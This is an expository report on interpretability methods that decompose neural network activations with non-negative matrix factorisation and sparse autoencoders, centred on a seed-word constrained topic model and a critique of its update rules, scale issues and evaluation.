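# Concept-anchored non-negative decomposition of neural network activations

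## Activations, features and names

Concept-anchored non-negative decomposition breaks a neural network's internal activity into parts, some of which stand for concepts that a person has chosen in advance. A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. The intermediate numbers are its activations. They hold whatever the network has extracted from the input so far, but they are not labelled. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour, therefore often begins by searching for meaningful units in the activations.

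Most methods find the units first and name them afterwards. Concept anchoring starts with the names, using a technique from topic modelling, a family of statistical methods that sort collections of text by theme. In *Constrained Non-negative Matrix Factorization for Guided Topic Modeling of Minority Topics*, Ebrahimi and Peltonen (2025) let an analyst guide the themes with a list of seed words. Chosen themes must give those words a minimum share of their weight, and documents without any seed word may contain only a limited amount of those themes. No published work appears to test these two constraints on network activations, so the case for them depends heavily on how closely activations resemble word counts.

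### The activation matrix

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At any one layer it holds d numbers for each token, one per neuron or dimension. Put the numbers for n tokens underneath one another and the result is the activation matrix A, with n rows and d columns. (In a model that reads images, a row may belong to a region of the picture.) In practice d often runs to thousands and n to millions. An invented example needs only four tokens and three neurons:

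| Token | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| river | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| shore | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| loan | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| bank | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Neuron 1 responds to water, neuron 2 to money, and neuron 3 to both, so it is hard to tell what neuron 3 is for by looking at it alone. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call a neuron polysemantic if it responds strongly to two distinct concepts and manipulating it affects the model's behaviour on both. They define a concept as a distinct unit of information that recurs across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it.

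Polysemantic neurons are typical of trained networks. A common explanation is superposition. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions but many more nearly perpendicular ones, which a network can use to store more concepts than it has neurons. The meaningful unit would then be a direction, or pattern across neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) checked whether single neurons could stand in for the directions they had found in Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's language model. For 82% of the directions they sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the direction.

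### Factorisation as a sum of parts

In the example, two patterns account for the whole table: h₁ = (2, 0, 1) and h₂ = (0, 3, 1). The row for "river" is 2h₁, "shore" is h₁, "loan" is h₂, and "bank", with its two meanings, is h₁ + h₂. These patterns are the features. They form the rows of the feature matrix H, which has K rows and d columns. The amounts form the coefficient matrix W, with n rows and K columns; its row for "bank" is (1, 1). Together they give

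A ≈ WH, or, entry by entry, Aᵢⱼ ≈ Σₖ Wᵢₖ Hₖⱼ.

This report always puts inputs in the rows of the table, as Ebrahimi and Peltonen do in their table of documents and words. Barez and colleagues put inputs in the columns. They also reserve the word "feature" for a structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. A row of H need not meet that standard, since fitting guarantees only a direction that helps reconstruct the table.

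Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) is a way to find such a description when A has no negative entries. One fixes K, then searches for W and H, also without negative entries, whose product is closest to A, for example by the sum of squared differences. Lee and Seung (1999), in *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization*, applied NMF to 2,429 images of faces and obtained features that looked like mouths, noses and other parts of a face. Principal component analysis, an older method that allows negative amounts, gave patterns that spread over the whole face. When applied to encyclopedia articles, NMF grouped related words, and "lead" appeared in one group with "copper" and "steel" and in another with "person" and "rules".

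The difference comes from subtraction. If coefficients could be negative, the features g₁ = (2, 3, 2) and g₂ = (0, 3, 1) would also rebuild the example exactly, with "river" as 2g₁ − 2g₂, or twice the pattern for "bank" minus twice the pattern for money. This is a strange account of "river", because it includes a large amount of money-related activity that the second feature then removes. Non-negative coefficients rule it out, because g₁ and g₂ are both positive on neuron 2, where "river" is zero. In the semi-NMF variant, H may have negative entries, so features can still offset one another on a single neuron, but no input can contain a negative amount of a feature.

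In this example, "river" and "loan" are pure cases, meaning that each has one feature and none of the other. Because of these cases, h₁ and h₂ are the only two non-negative features that reproduce the table exactly, apart from order and scale. Barez and colleagues note that NMF has a unique solution under assumptions of this kind. Real activations may not include pure cases.

### Sparse autoencoders

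The standard tool for language models is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small two-layer network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active units, called latents. In the version that Templeton and colleagues trained, the first layer, the encoder, takes a row a of the activation matrix and computes a strength for each latent, zₖ = max(0, eₖ·a + bₖ), with learned weights eₖ and a learned offset bₖ. The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the row as a weighted sum of directions, â = c + Σₖ zₖhₖ, where c is a constant vector. Training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ Σₖ zₖ‖hₖ‖, averaged over many tokens. The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises activity, so most latents stay at zero on any given token. Their largest SAE had about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and it accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.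 In the notation above, the strengths z form a row of W and the directions hₖ are the rows of H, so apart from the constant c, an SAE is a factorisation with non-negative coefficients. The trained encoder computes these coefficients in one step, and the sparsity penalty constrains the factorisation, as a small K does in NMF.

### Names after the fact

NMF and SAEs find directions in activations and the tokens on which each direction is active, but they don't name them. A person or a language model then reads the strongest examples and proposes a label. Templeton and colleagues named one latent "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" after looking at the 20 texts that activated it most. They then had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate roughly 1,000 of the latent's activations on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations fitted the label very well,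 while weaker ones also occurred on text about other bridges and tourist attractions. In *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a reader of the paper objects that such a label gives "a false sense of security", because most of the time the latent is active the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues worry less about weak activations, arguing that the largest ones have the most effect on what the model does. They had more trouble measuring how reliably a latent responds when its supposed concept is present, which is what matters to anyone who starts from a concept and wants to detect it.

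Someone looking for a latent that matches a particular concept may not find one. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest sparse autoencoder (SAE).

A concept may also be split across several latents. In an example from *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), commas, periods and question marks each have their own latent, and no latent responds to punctuation in general. The training objective can favour this splitting. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an artificial distribution on which a randomly constructed set of 1,000 latents has a lower combined reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best possible set of two.

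A latent can also fail to activate on some instances of its concept. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes a latent for female names that does not activate on "Lily" because a more specialised latent activates instead. This is called absorption, and the sparsity penalty can favour it. Suppose "female name" and "Lily" are two perpendicular directions of length one, both present in the token at strength one. Two separate latents incur a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent that points halfway between the directions reconstructs the same vector at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. If "Lily" is always a female name, the merged latent loses no accuracy, and the general latent no longer activates on "Lily". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports mean absorption rates of up to about 0.35 across a range of SAEs, rising with the number of latents and with sparsity. Its mathematical analysis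 covers only one simple family of dictionaries and leaves open whether the best solution in general shows absorption.

Even an accurate label applies only to a latent from one training run. Squires and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* that the same SAE, trained on the same data from different random starting values, can recover very different concepts. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of the latents reappear from one run to the next. Rare or context-specific latents tend to vary more between runs than frequent, semantically clear ones, which is a problem if the concept of interest is rare.

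### Sparse autoencoders as topic models

A topic model also has a data table, a W and an H. The table counts how often each word occurs in each document. Each row of H is a topic, represented as a list of weights on words, and W records how much of each topic a document contains. Seed words constrain H and W, but the algebra doesn't require the data to be text, so the same constraints could be applied to activations. That alone is a weak reason to expect useful results. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2026) gives a stronger one by deriving the SAE's training objective from a topic model.

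Girrbach and Akata base their derivation on latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA). In LDA, each document has a mixture θ of topics, and each word is generated by drawing a topic from θ and then a word from that topic's distribution. Girrbach and Akata replace the words with vectors and model an embedding, the vector that a network computes for a whole document or image, as the sum of many contributions plus Gaussian noise. For each contribution, the model draws a topic from θ, a direction near that topic's mean direction μₖ, and a positive strength. The expected embedding is then a linear mixture of topic directions, just as expected word counts in LDA are a linear mixture of word distributions.

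To get from here to an SAE they assume that the contributions are very many and very small but add up to a finite total, that every contribution to a topic points exactly along μₖ, and that the topics' total strengths are independent given θ. Write s for the total strength of an embedding a, and z = sθ for the amounts of the topics in it. The most probable s and θ are then those that minimise

‖a − Σₖ zₖμₖ‖² / 2σ² + βs + (1 − κ) log s + Σₖ (1 − αₖ) log θₖ,

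where σ² is the variance of the noise, β and κ shape the prior expectation about total strength, and the αₖ shape the prior expectation about the mixture. With κ and every αₖ equal to 1, both logarithmic terms vanish. Since the mixture θ sums to one, s is simply the sum of the zₖ, and what remains is a squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of non-negative coefficients. That is the SAE objective, for directions of length one and no constant vector.

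The equivalence is somewhat looser than the title suggests. One step replaces the mixture that the contributions happen to produce with the document's underlying mixture. Girrbach and Akata justify this step for large κ, but then set κ to 1 to obtain the penalty. The argument also covers the decoder and the penalty but leaves out the encoder, which in a working SAE only approximates the best coefficients.

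Their experiments give the view some support. They trained SAEs with 3,072 latents on document embeddings from five text collections, then learned which words went with which latents and merged the latents into topics. To test the topics, they asked a language model to identify an intruder added to five words from one topic. With 50 topics, it succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 45% for the best of eight other topic models and about 17% for random guessing. However, these embeddings summarise whole documents, while the rows of A usually correspond to single tokens, for which "a mixture of themes" is a less natural description.

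On this view, latents are thematic components, recurring subjects whose amounts add up to explain an embedding. Steering means adding a feature direction to the activations while the model runs in order to move its output towards a concept. Girrbach and Akata conclude that single latents may be poor tools for this, and they point to published failures. Templeton and colleagues, however, succeeded with at least some latents. When they held the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its maximum, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. When they raised a latent for errors in code, the model produced a false error message for a correct program. The two positions are compatible because the topic model describes the composition of activations, not how later layers use them. It therefore gives no basis for predicting whether a particular component will work for steering.

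### Columns without names

Activations in most layers of a language model include both positive and negative values, unlike word counts, which are never negative. Barez and colleagues therefore consider classical NMF unsuitable for activations, and warn that preprocessing them to be non-negative may distort the structure of the activation space.

The larger difficulty for naming is that the columns of a word-count table are words, whereas a column of an activation matrix has no meaning that a person could put on a list. With word counts, a topic with its largest weights on "therapy" and "anxiety" is readable without opening a document, and the share of its weight on seed words is a sum over columns. Girrbach and Akata's model does not solve this problem, because its topic directions are not word embeddings and their experiments introduce words only after training, with the SAE frozen.

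SAEs are often fitted to the residual stream, the running sum that passes from layer to layer in a language model. Even the choice of columns is close to arbitrary there. As Templeton and colleagues note, the residual stream has to a first approximation no privileged basis, so its individual axes carry no special meaning. If R is a rotation matrix, AR ≈ W(HR) has exactly the same squared error and coefficients as A ≈ WH, but the share of a feature's weight on a given column changes. A feature (1, 0) has all its weight on the first column. After a 45-degree rotation it is about (0.71, 0.71), with half its weight on that column, and after a 90-degree rotation it has none there. A seed share computed on raw activation columns would therefore depend on the coordinate system as much as on the feature. The limit on coefficients is easier to carry over because it applies to rows, and each row of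 A still belongs to a piece of text that either contains a seed word or does not.

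## Seed words and prevalence limits in the original topic model

An unguided topic model tends to fill all of its topics with common subjects. Ebrahimi and Peltonen wanted to find out how viewers of Finnish YouTube channels discuss mental health, which is rare in the comments and often takes up only a few words of one. They call such subjects minority topics. An expert can usually list some words that point to a minority topic but may not know which themes the discussion falls into. They therefore ask for a single list of seed words, and the model divides the discussion into themes during fitting.

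### Earlier ways of using seed words

Most earlier models require the user to assign seed words to particular topics. Jagarlamudi, Daumé III and Udupa's SeededLDA (2012) extends LDA with one set of seed words per topic. *Toward Interpretable Topic Discovery via Anchored Correlation Explanation* (2016) explains that each SeededLDA topic is a mixture of two word distributions, one seeded and one unseeded. The keyATM model, from *Keyword Assisted Topic Models* (2020), also takes a set of keywords per topic but allows additional topics without keywords. It initially favours the keywords, and the data then determine how much they matter to each topic.

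*Anchored Correlation Explanation* (2016) describes Anchored CorEx, which searches for maximally informative topics without making assumptions about how documents are generated. It uses only the presence or absence of each word. The user chooses which words to anchor to which topics, and how strongly.

GuidedNMF is the most similar method, since it is also a matrix factorisation. In *On a Guided Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2020), the user supplies weighted groups of words called "seed topics". The topics have to reconstruct these groups as well as the documents, and an extra matrix shows which topics formed around which group. *Guided Semi-Supervised Non-negative Matrix Factorization on Legal Documents* (2022) restates the method with a separate vector for every seed word and a parameter that sets the seeds' weight. This version doesn't require the user to group the words, so Ebrahimi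 and Peltonen's model is not the only one that accepts an undivided list. The larger difference is that GuidedNMF pulls the topics towards the seeds throughout the fitting, whereas a limit has no effect once a topic satisfies it. Ebrahimi and Peltonen wanted milder guidance because they argue that guided models often overfit to their seed words.

### Two one-sided limits

Call the table of word counts V. Ebrahimi and Peltonen reweight its entries so that words common to many documents count for less, and approximate it by WH, the topic amounts times the word weights. The fit minimises the generalised Kullback-Leibler divergence,

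D(V‖WH) = Σᵢⱼ [Vᵢⱼ log(Vᵢⱼ/(WH)ᵢⱼ) − Vᵢⱼ + (WH)ᵢⱼ].

Each term is zero if the model reproduces the entry exactly and positive otherwise. If a word occurs four times and the model's value is 2, the term is 4 log 2 − 4 + 2, or about 0.77. If the word doesn't occur at all, the term is the model's value, 2. The last two parts of each term extend the ordinary Kullback-Leibler divergence from probability distributions to non-negative numbers that need not sum to one. Multiplying V and WH by ten multiplies this loss by ten but a squared error by a hundred, so large counts dominate the fit less than they would under squared error.

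The user decides how many of the K topics to guide. Let G be the set of guided topics, S the set of seed words, and I₀ the set of documents that contain no seed word. The prevalence constraint is

Wᵢₖ ≤ W_max for every document i in I₀ and every topic k in G.

The seed-share constraint is

sₖ = Σⱼ∈S Hₖⱼ / Σⱼ Hₖⱼ ≥ θ_min for every topic k in G.

Suppose the seed words are "therapy" and "anxiety", and a guided topic has weight 3 on "therapy", 1 on "anxiety", 4 on "doctor" and 2 on "school". Its seed share is 4/10, which just meets a θ_min of 0.4. It would still meet the limit if all the seed weight were on "therapy". A comment with a seed word, such as "my therapy starts on Monday", may contain any amount of this topic, including none. The comment "the doctor came to our school" has no seed word, so the cap applies to it even though "doctor" and "school" both have weight in the topic.

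The user does not need to divide the seed words into topics or estimate how common the subject is. According to Ebrahimi and Peltonen, the seed list doesn't need to be complete either. Both limits are one-sided. Documents with seed words don't have to contain a guided topic, and free topics may use seed words. The limits therefore don't guarantee that a guided topic is used in any document, since a topic with all its weight on seed words and a coefficient of zero in every document satisfies both. Only the reconstruction loss favors fits that use the guided topics and discourages two of them from being copies of each other.

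### From limits to update rules

To combine the loss with the limits, Ebrahimi and Peltonen form a Lagrangian, a function that adds a price for each violation:

L = D(V‖WH) + Σ λᵢₖ(Wᵢₖ − W_max) + Σ μₖ(θ_min − sₖ).

The λ sum runs over documents in I₀ and guided topics, and the μ sum runs over guided topics. The multipliers λ and μ weight the limits in L. An optimum must satisfy the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions: the gradient of L is zero for every positive entry of W and H, all the limits hold, no multiplier is negative, and a multiplier can be positive only if its limit is exactly met.

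Write rᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ/(WH)ᵢⱼ for the ratio of the observed value to the model's value. The gradient of L with respect to a capped coefficient is Σⱼ Hₖⱼ(1 − rᵢⱼ) + λᵢₖ. Setting it to zero and separating the positive from the negative terms gives the update

Wᵢₖ ← Wᵢₖ · Σⱼ Hₖⱼrᵢⱼ / (Σⱼ Hₖⱼ + λᵢₖ).

For coefficients without a cap, λᵢₖ is zero and this is the standard NMF rule. If the model underestimates the words of topic k in document i, the ratios exceed one and the coefficient grows. A positive λᵢₖ enlarges the denominator, which makes the coefficient smaller. Because the factor is never negative, W stays non-negative.

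The update for H comes in two forms. Let Dₖ = Σⱼ Hₖⱼ be the total weight of topic k, and let δⱼ be 1 for seed words and 0 for other words. The form that Ebrahimi and Peltonen used in their experiments puts the whole constraint term in the denominator:

Hₖⱼ ← Hₖⱼ · Σᵢ Wᵢₖrᵢⱼ / [Σᵢ Wᵢₖ + μₖ(sₖ − δⱼ)/Dₖ].

For an ordinary word this adds μₖsₖ/Dₖ to the denominator, which lowers the word's weight. For a seed word it subtracts μₖ(1 − sₖ)/Dₖ, which raises the weight as long as the denominator remains positive. With a large enough μₖ the denominator turns negative, and so does the weight. The alternative form moves the subtracted part to the numerator, where it becomes an addition:

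Hₖⱼ ← Hₖⱼ · [Σᵢ Wᵢₖrᵢⱼ + μₖδⱼ/Dₖ] / [Σᵢ Wᵢₖ + μₖsₖ/Dₖ].

This expression has no minus signs, so H cannot become negative whatever the value of μₖ. For a seed word with Σᵢ Wᵢₖrᵢⱼ = Σᵢ Wᵢₖ = 2, in a topic with Dₖ = 1, sₖ = 0.1 and μₖ = 3, the subtracting form multiplies the weight by 2/(2 − 2.7), or about −2.9, and the alternative multiplies it by 5/2.3, or about 2.2. Both forms leave a weight unchanged at the same points, where the gradient is zero. Ebrahimi and Peltonen preferred the subtracting form because it resembles the update for W, and they report that its denominator never became negative in their experiments.

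After each pass through W and H, the algorithm adjusts the multipliers. If a limit holds with room to spare, its multiplier returns to zero. Otherwise the multiplier grows in proportion to the violation:

λᵢₖ ← max(0, λᵢₖ + η(Wᵢₖ − W_max)),  μₖ ← max(0, μₖ + η(θ_min − sₖ)),

where η is a learning rate. Fitting ends when the objective stops changing.

Ebrahimi and Peltonen leave a proof of convergence to future work. Over ten random starts, the average loss fell steadily and levelled off, but they point out that this doesn't show the algorithm reached even a local minimum. *Multiplicative Updates for NMF with beta Divergences under Disjoint Equality Constraints*, by Leplat, Gillis and Idier, gives related updates for constraints that fix a value exactly.

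### How mild is the cap?

Ebrahimi and Peltonen call their constraints mild, but they set W_max to 10⁻⁹, with θ_min at 0.4 and η at 0.001. If the weights of each topic sum to one, Wᵢₖ is the amount of word weight in document i that the model attributes to topic k. A ten-word comment without a seed word could then contain at most about a billionth of a word's worth of a guided topic. This cap is effectively zero, so the seed list acts as a filter. For example, the model can't assign a comment about not being able to get out of bed to any guided topic if the comment contains no listed word. The fit can still learn new words for the subject, but only from comments that also contain a seed word, so an incomplete list does more harm than "mild" suggests.

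This reading depends on a fixed scale for the topics, and the printed algorithms include no step that fixes one. For example, a guided topic might have a coefficient of 2 in a comment without seed words. If we divide the topic's column of W by two billion and multiply its row of H by two billion, the product WH stays the same, and so does the loss. The seed share is also unchanged, because it is a ratio, but the coefficient is now 10⁻⁹ and satisfies the cap. The same rescaling works for any positive W_max, so without a fixed scale the cap rules out no reconstruction. Ebrahimi and Peltonen refer to W as a distribution of topics over documents, which suggests that they had some normalisation in mind.

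Even with a fixed scale, the multipliers act slowly. A violation of 1 raises λᵢₖ by only 0.001 per pass, and smaller violations raise it by less. For example, suppose a coefficient starts at 1 in a comment without seed words, the topic weights sum to one, and the data push the coefficient neither up nor down. After 20 passes of the two updates, it is still above 0.8, and it takes about 500 passes to fall below 10⁻⁹. Once the coefficient falls below the cap, the multiplier returns to zero and the coefficient can grow again, although an active cap needs a positive multiplier to hold the coefficient in place.

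The seed-share constraint takes effect even more slowly. Its violation can't exceed 0.4, so μₖ is at most 0.008 after 20 passes. For a seed word, the ratio of the constraint term to the rest of the denominator is μₖ(1 − sₖ)/Tₖ, where Tₖ = DₖΣᵢWᵢₖ is the total word weight the topic accounts for. With a Tₖ of 100, this ratio is less than 0.01%. Ebrahimi and Peltonen report that the loss falls steeply in the first 20 iterations and changes little afterwards, so at these values the limits would have almost no influence while the topics form. This could also explain why the denominator of the subtracting form never became negative.

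Their published topics don't fit this picture well. The guided topics are full of mental health words and the free ones contain hardly any, so something must have separated them. The runs may have been very long, or the public code may include a step that the printed algorithms omit. The paper doesn't settle this. It states both that the updates guarantee the constraints and that the constraints do not hold at every iteration. It gives neither the final seed shares nor the largest final coefficient in comments without seed words.

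There are more direct ways to impose both limits. If the cap is practically zero, one can set the capped coefficients to exactly zero at the start. They then stay at zero, because multiplicative updates and topic rescaling only multiply them by some factor. If the cap is meant to allow nonzero values, one can run the standard update and then replace any capped coefficient above W_max with W_max. With H fixed, the standard update minimises an upper bound on the loss. For each coefficient w, that bound has the form aw − c log w plus a constant, with a and c positive. It falls until w = c/a and then rises, so the best permitted value is the smaller of c/a and W_max, which is the value clipping gives. The loss therefore cannot increase if the previous W respected the cap. The scale must still be fixed, or H can grow to compensate.

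The same argument gives a direct step for the seed share. If sₖ is below θ_min after the standard update for H, this step multiplies the seed weights by θ_min/sₖ and all the other weights by (1 − θ_min)/(1 − sₖ). With a share of 0.1 and a limit of 0.4, the seed weights quadruple, the other weights fall by a third and the topic's total stays the same. Ebrahimi and Peltonen use neither of these steps, but both steps enforce the limits after every pass without a learning rate. Moving values back to the edge of their permitted range is a familiar technique in NMF. A projected-gradient solver from National Taiwan University's *Non-negative Matrix Factorization (NMF)* works this way and, according to its documentation, converges faster than multiplicative updates.

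### A test with injected words

To test whether the model finds minority topics, Ebrahimi and Peltonen made a set of comments with known topics. They drew 500 Finnish comments at random from their YouTube data, averaging ten words each, and wrote word lists for 18 mental-health topics such as suicide and anxiety. Each comment had a 10% chance of being selected for modification. For each selected comment, they chose one of the 18 topics at random and inserted four words from that topic's list at random positions. They labelled all other comments as background.

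That makes about 50 comments with a signal, or fewer than three per true topic, and about 200 injected words among roughly 5,000. Each model fitted 20 topics, seven of them guided in the constrained model, so the guided topics could not match the 18 true topics one to one.

Ebrahimi and Peltonen score the model by assigning each comment to its largest topic. They measure purity in a version they adapted to minority topics. For every fitted topic that contains at least one injected comment, they count the comments with its most frequent injected label, then sum these counts and divide by the total number of comments in those topics. A topic with 16 background comments, three anxiety comments and one suicide comment would add 3 to the numerator and 20 to the denominator. Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much information the assignment gives about the true labels, on a scale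 from 0 to 1. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each true topic's word distribution with that of the closest fitted topic, and lower values are better.

| Model | Purity | NMI | Mean Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained NMF | 0.177 | 0.245 | 0.538 |
| Plain NMF | 0.097 | 0.185 | 0.545 |
| SeededLDA | 0.092 | 0.166 | 0.620 |
| keyATM | 0.088 | 0.179 | 0.535 |
| GuidedNMF | 0.072 | 0.225 | 0.678 |
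| Anchored CorEx | 0.068 | 0.170 | 0.622 |

The constrained model has the best purity and NMI of the 12 models compared, six of which the table omits. Its purity is still low, with between four and five other comments in its topics for every comment that carries its topic's main injected label. Plain NMF, which uses no seed words, has the second-best purity, so seed words gave the other seeded models no advantage on this measure. Ebrahimi and Peltonen found that the topics from SeededLDA and Anchored CorEx consisted largely of seed words.

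The constrained model's advantage disappears on topic quality. Ebrahimi and Peltonen say in the main text that it performs best, but keyATM has a slightly lower average divergence, and in the appendix they call their model, plain NMF and keyATM "comparable to each other". The constrained model does have the best single match, with a divergence of 0.393 compared with 0.465 for keyATM. If the divergence uses natural logarithms, as the largest reported values suggest, two distributions with no words in common score 0.693. On that scale, all three leading models are closer on average to no overlap than to a perfect match.

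The purity measure also favours the constrained model by design, because it penalises background comments that end up in the same topic as injected ones, and the cap is meant to keep comments without seed words out of guided topics. The size of this advantage depends on how many injected words are also seeds, which the paper does not report. If most were, the seed list alone would be nearly enough to identify the 50 comments. Some background comments may also be about mental health, since they come from channels focused on it.

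It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the cap. Ebrahimi and Peltonen tested W_max at 10⁻¹², 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶ and θ_min at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Purity ranged from 0.234 to 0.317 and NMI from 0.186 to 0.201, with no consistent trend in W_max. All three caps are practically zero, and they did not run the model without a cap or with a large one. Purity varied by 0.083 across these nearly equivalent settings, about as much as the 0.080 by which the constrained model beats plain NMF in the main comparison. The paper gives no error bars for purity or NMI, so readers can't tell whether the improvement is larger than the variation between runs.

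With more topics, the constrained model still has the highest purity, but sometimes only narrowly. At 30 topics, ten of them guided, it scores 0.172, compared with 0.165 for SeededLDA and 0.147 for plain NMF. At 50 topics, it scores 0.190 and keyATM scores 0.184. The difference is larger at 80 topics, where the constrained model scores 0.292 and SeededLDA, the next best, scores 0.238. A consistent lead across several topic counts is better evidence than a lead at one, although all of these runs use the same 500 comments and the same 50 or so injections.

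### YouTube comments without labels

The full dataset has about 5.6 million comments on the videos of 20 Finnish YouTubers, whom public health experts had identified for their mental-health content. Filtering left about 3 million comments, averaging seven words each. Ebrahimi and Peltonen fitted 50 topics to these and guided 15 of them. Their reported minimum document frequency of 0.2 is hard to interpret. Read as a proportion, it would remove every word that occurs in fewer than a fifth of the comments. Few words are that common in such short texts, and "schizophrenia", which appears in a published topic, is very unlikely to be one of them.

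Many of the guided topics look reasonable, such as one with "treatment", "support" and "anxiety" among its main words and another with "family", "father", "mother" and "child". Others are mixed. Ebrahimi and Peltonen read a topic led by "expectation", "Christmas" and "mental health problem" as being about how mental health problems may get worse around holidays. Its most typical comments include some about looking forward to Christmas and others that use the phrase "expectation versus reality". A topic led by "trust", "pain" and "psychosis" includes comments about whether to trust celebrities, politicians and computer security. A seed share of 0.4 allows such mixtures because up to 60% of a guided topic's weight can be on any other words.

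Nobody has labelled these comments by topic, so Ebrahimi and Peltonen (2025) report no purity, NMI or divergence for them. They write that human assessment would measure a topic's meaning more reliably than automatic scores, but they state in their *Responsible NLP Checklist* that they used no human annotators. The dataset is not public, so other researchers cannot check the topics against the same comments.

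## Preparing activations for the factorisation

Before fitting a factorisation, an analyst must choose the rows and columns of A and decide how to handle its negative entries. These choices affect which features the fit can find, and some of them weaken the reasons for wanting non-negative coefficients.

### Layer and site

Most language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The MLP computes a row of neuron activations a from the token's residual-stream vector and then adds a result to the residual stream. Apart from constant terms, that result is

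aM = Σⱼ aⱼmⱼ,

where mⱼ, a row of the matrix M, is the direction that neuron j adds. The columns of A can therefore be MLP neurons, dimensions of the MLP's output or dimensions of the residual stream.

*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) factorises MLP neuron activations. The network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so the neuron axes, unlike those of the residual stream, are not arbitrary, and it makes sense to look for features that involve only a few neurons. The drawback is that one MLP's neurons show only what that MLP contributes. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues, 2024) uses the residual stream instead, because that stream accumulates the outputs of all previous layers.

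The best layer to take activations from depends on whether the features will be used to detect concepts or to steer the model. Shafran and colleagues compared layers of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0. Their detection score is the logarithm of the ratio between how closely a feature matches sentences that express its label and how closely it matches neutral sentences. It averaged 2.99 in layer 0, 0.81 in layer 12 and 2.35 in layer 18. Their combined score for steering and fluency, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 0.10 in layer 0 and 0.45 in layer 23. They suspect that detection is easy in the first layer because attention has not yet mixed many concepts into each token. Features within a layer varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 1.55 for detection in layer 0, so these averages don't reliably show which layer is clearest for a particular concept.

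### Rows, centring and scale

Shafran and colleagues use one row per token. The alternative is to average the token activations in each passage into one row. If A = WH holds exactly for the tokens, the averaged rows have the same features, with averaged coefficients. But a concept with strength 1 in one token out of twenty, and 0 in the rest, has strength only 0.05 in the average. Averaging also removes many of the pure cases that help make a factorisation unique, since a passage usually contains more than one subject.

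The analyst can also select rows. Parekh and colleagues, who study an image-captioning model, choose a word such as "dog" and take one vector per image, from the point where the model produces that word. Every row then has "dog" in common, and the features describe differences among the pictures. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) uses 300 sentences from Wikipedia pages about a concept and 300 from Wikipedia in general. A balanced sample gives a rare concept more influence on the fit, but the resulting coefficients don't show how often the concept occurs in ordinary text.

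Centring subtracts the mean of each column, as is routine in principal component analysis. Here it creates negative entries even in a non-negative table, and a coefficient of zero no longer means that a feature is absent from the original activations. Centred rows also sum to zero. If WH reproduces them exactly, then Σₖ(ΣᵢWᵢₖ)hₖ = 0, so the features used in the fit must cancel when weighted by their total coefficients, which are positive. An exact fit to centred data that span r dimensions therefore needs at least r + 1 features, compared with r if coefficients may be negative. Shafran and colleagues describe no centring step.

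Scaling is less disruptive. Under squared error, a few tokens with very large activations can dominate the fit. Dividing each row by its length prevents this and only divides that row's coefficients by the same number, so any cap on coefficients must use the new scale. Dividing columns by positive constants is also reversible, but it changes how much each neuron counts in the fit and which entries of a feature are largest.

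### Negative activations

Some networks apply ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, to their neurons, so their activations are already non-negative and NMF can use them unchanged. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU whose output can fall to about −0.17. Many newer models, including Llama, have gated MLPs, which multiply each neuron's value by a second number computed from the same token. That number can be negative, so negative activations can be as large as positive ones.

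Suppose three tokens have the activations P = (3, −1), Q = (3, −4) and R = (−3, 1) on two neurons. P and Q differ only on the second neuron, and R is the exact opposite of P. The table shows the three vectors after each treatment, with the distances and the cosines of the angles between them (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite).

| Treatment | P | Q | R | Distance P–Q | Distance P–R | Cosine P–Q | Cosine P–R |
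|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (semi-NMF) | (3, −1) | (3, −4) | (−3, 1) | 3 | 6.32 | 0.82 | −1 |
| Shifting | (6, 3) | (6, 0) | (0, 5) | 3 | 6.32 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Clipping | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 3.16 | 1 | 0 |
| Splitting | (3, 0, 0, 1) | (3, 0, 0, 4) | (0, 3, 1, 0) | 3 | 4.47 | 0.82 | 0 |

**Shifting** adds a constant to each column (here 3 and 4) to make its lowest value zero. Distances stay the same, but directions change because the origin has moved. P and R, which were opposites, now point in fairly similar directions. A token with no activity becomes (3, 4), which NMF has to represent with a positive amount of at least one feature. One extreme value can also determine the shift for a whole column. If a neuron reaches −50 on a single token, every other token gains 50 on that neuron.

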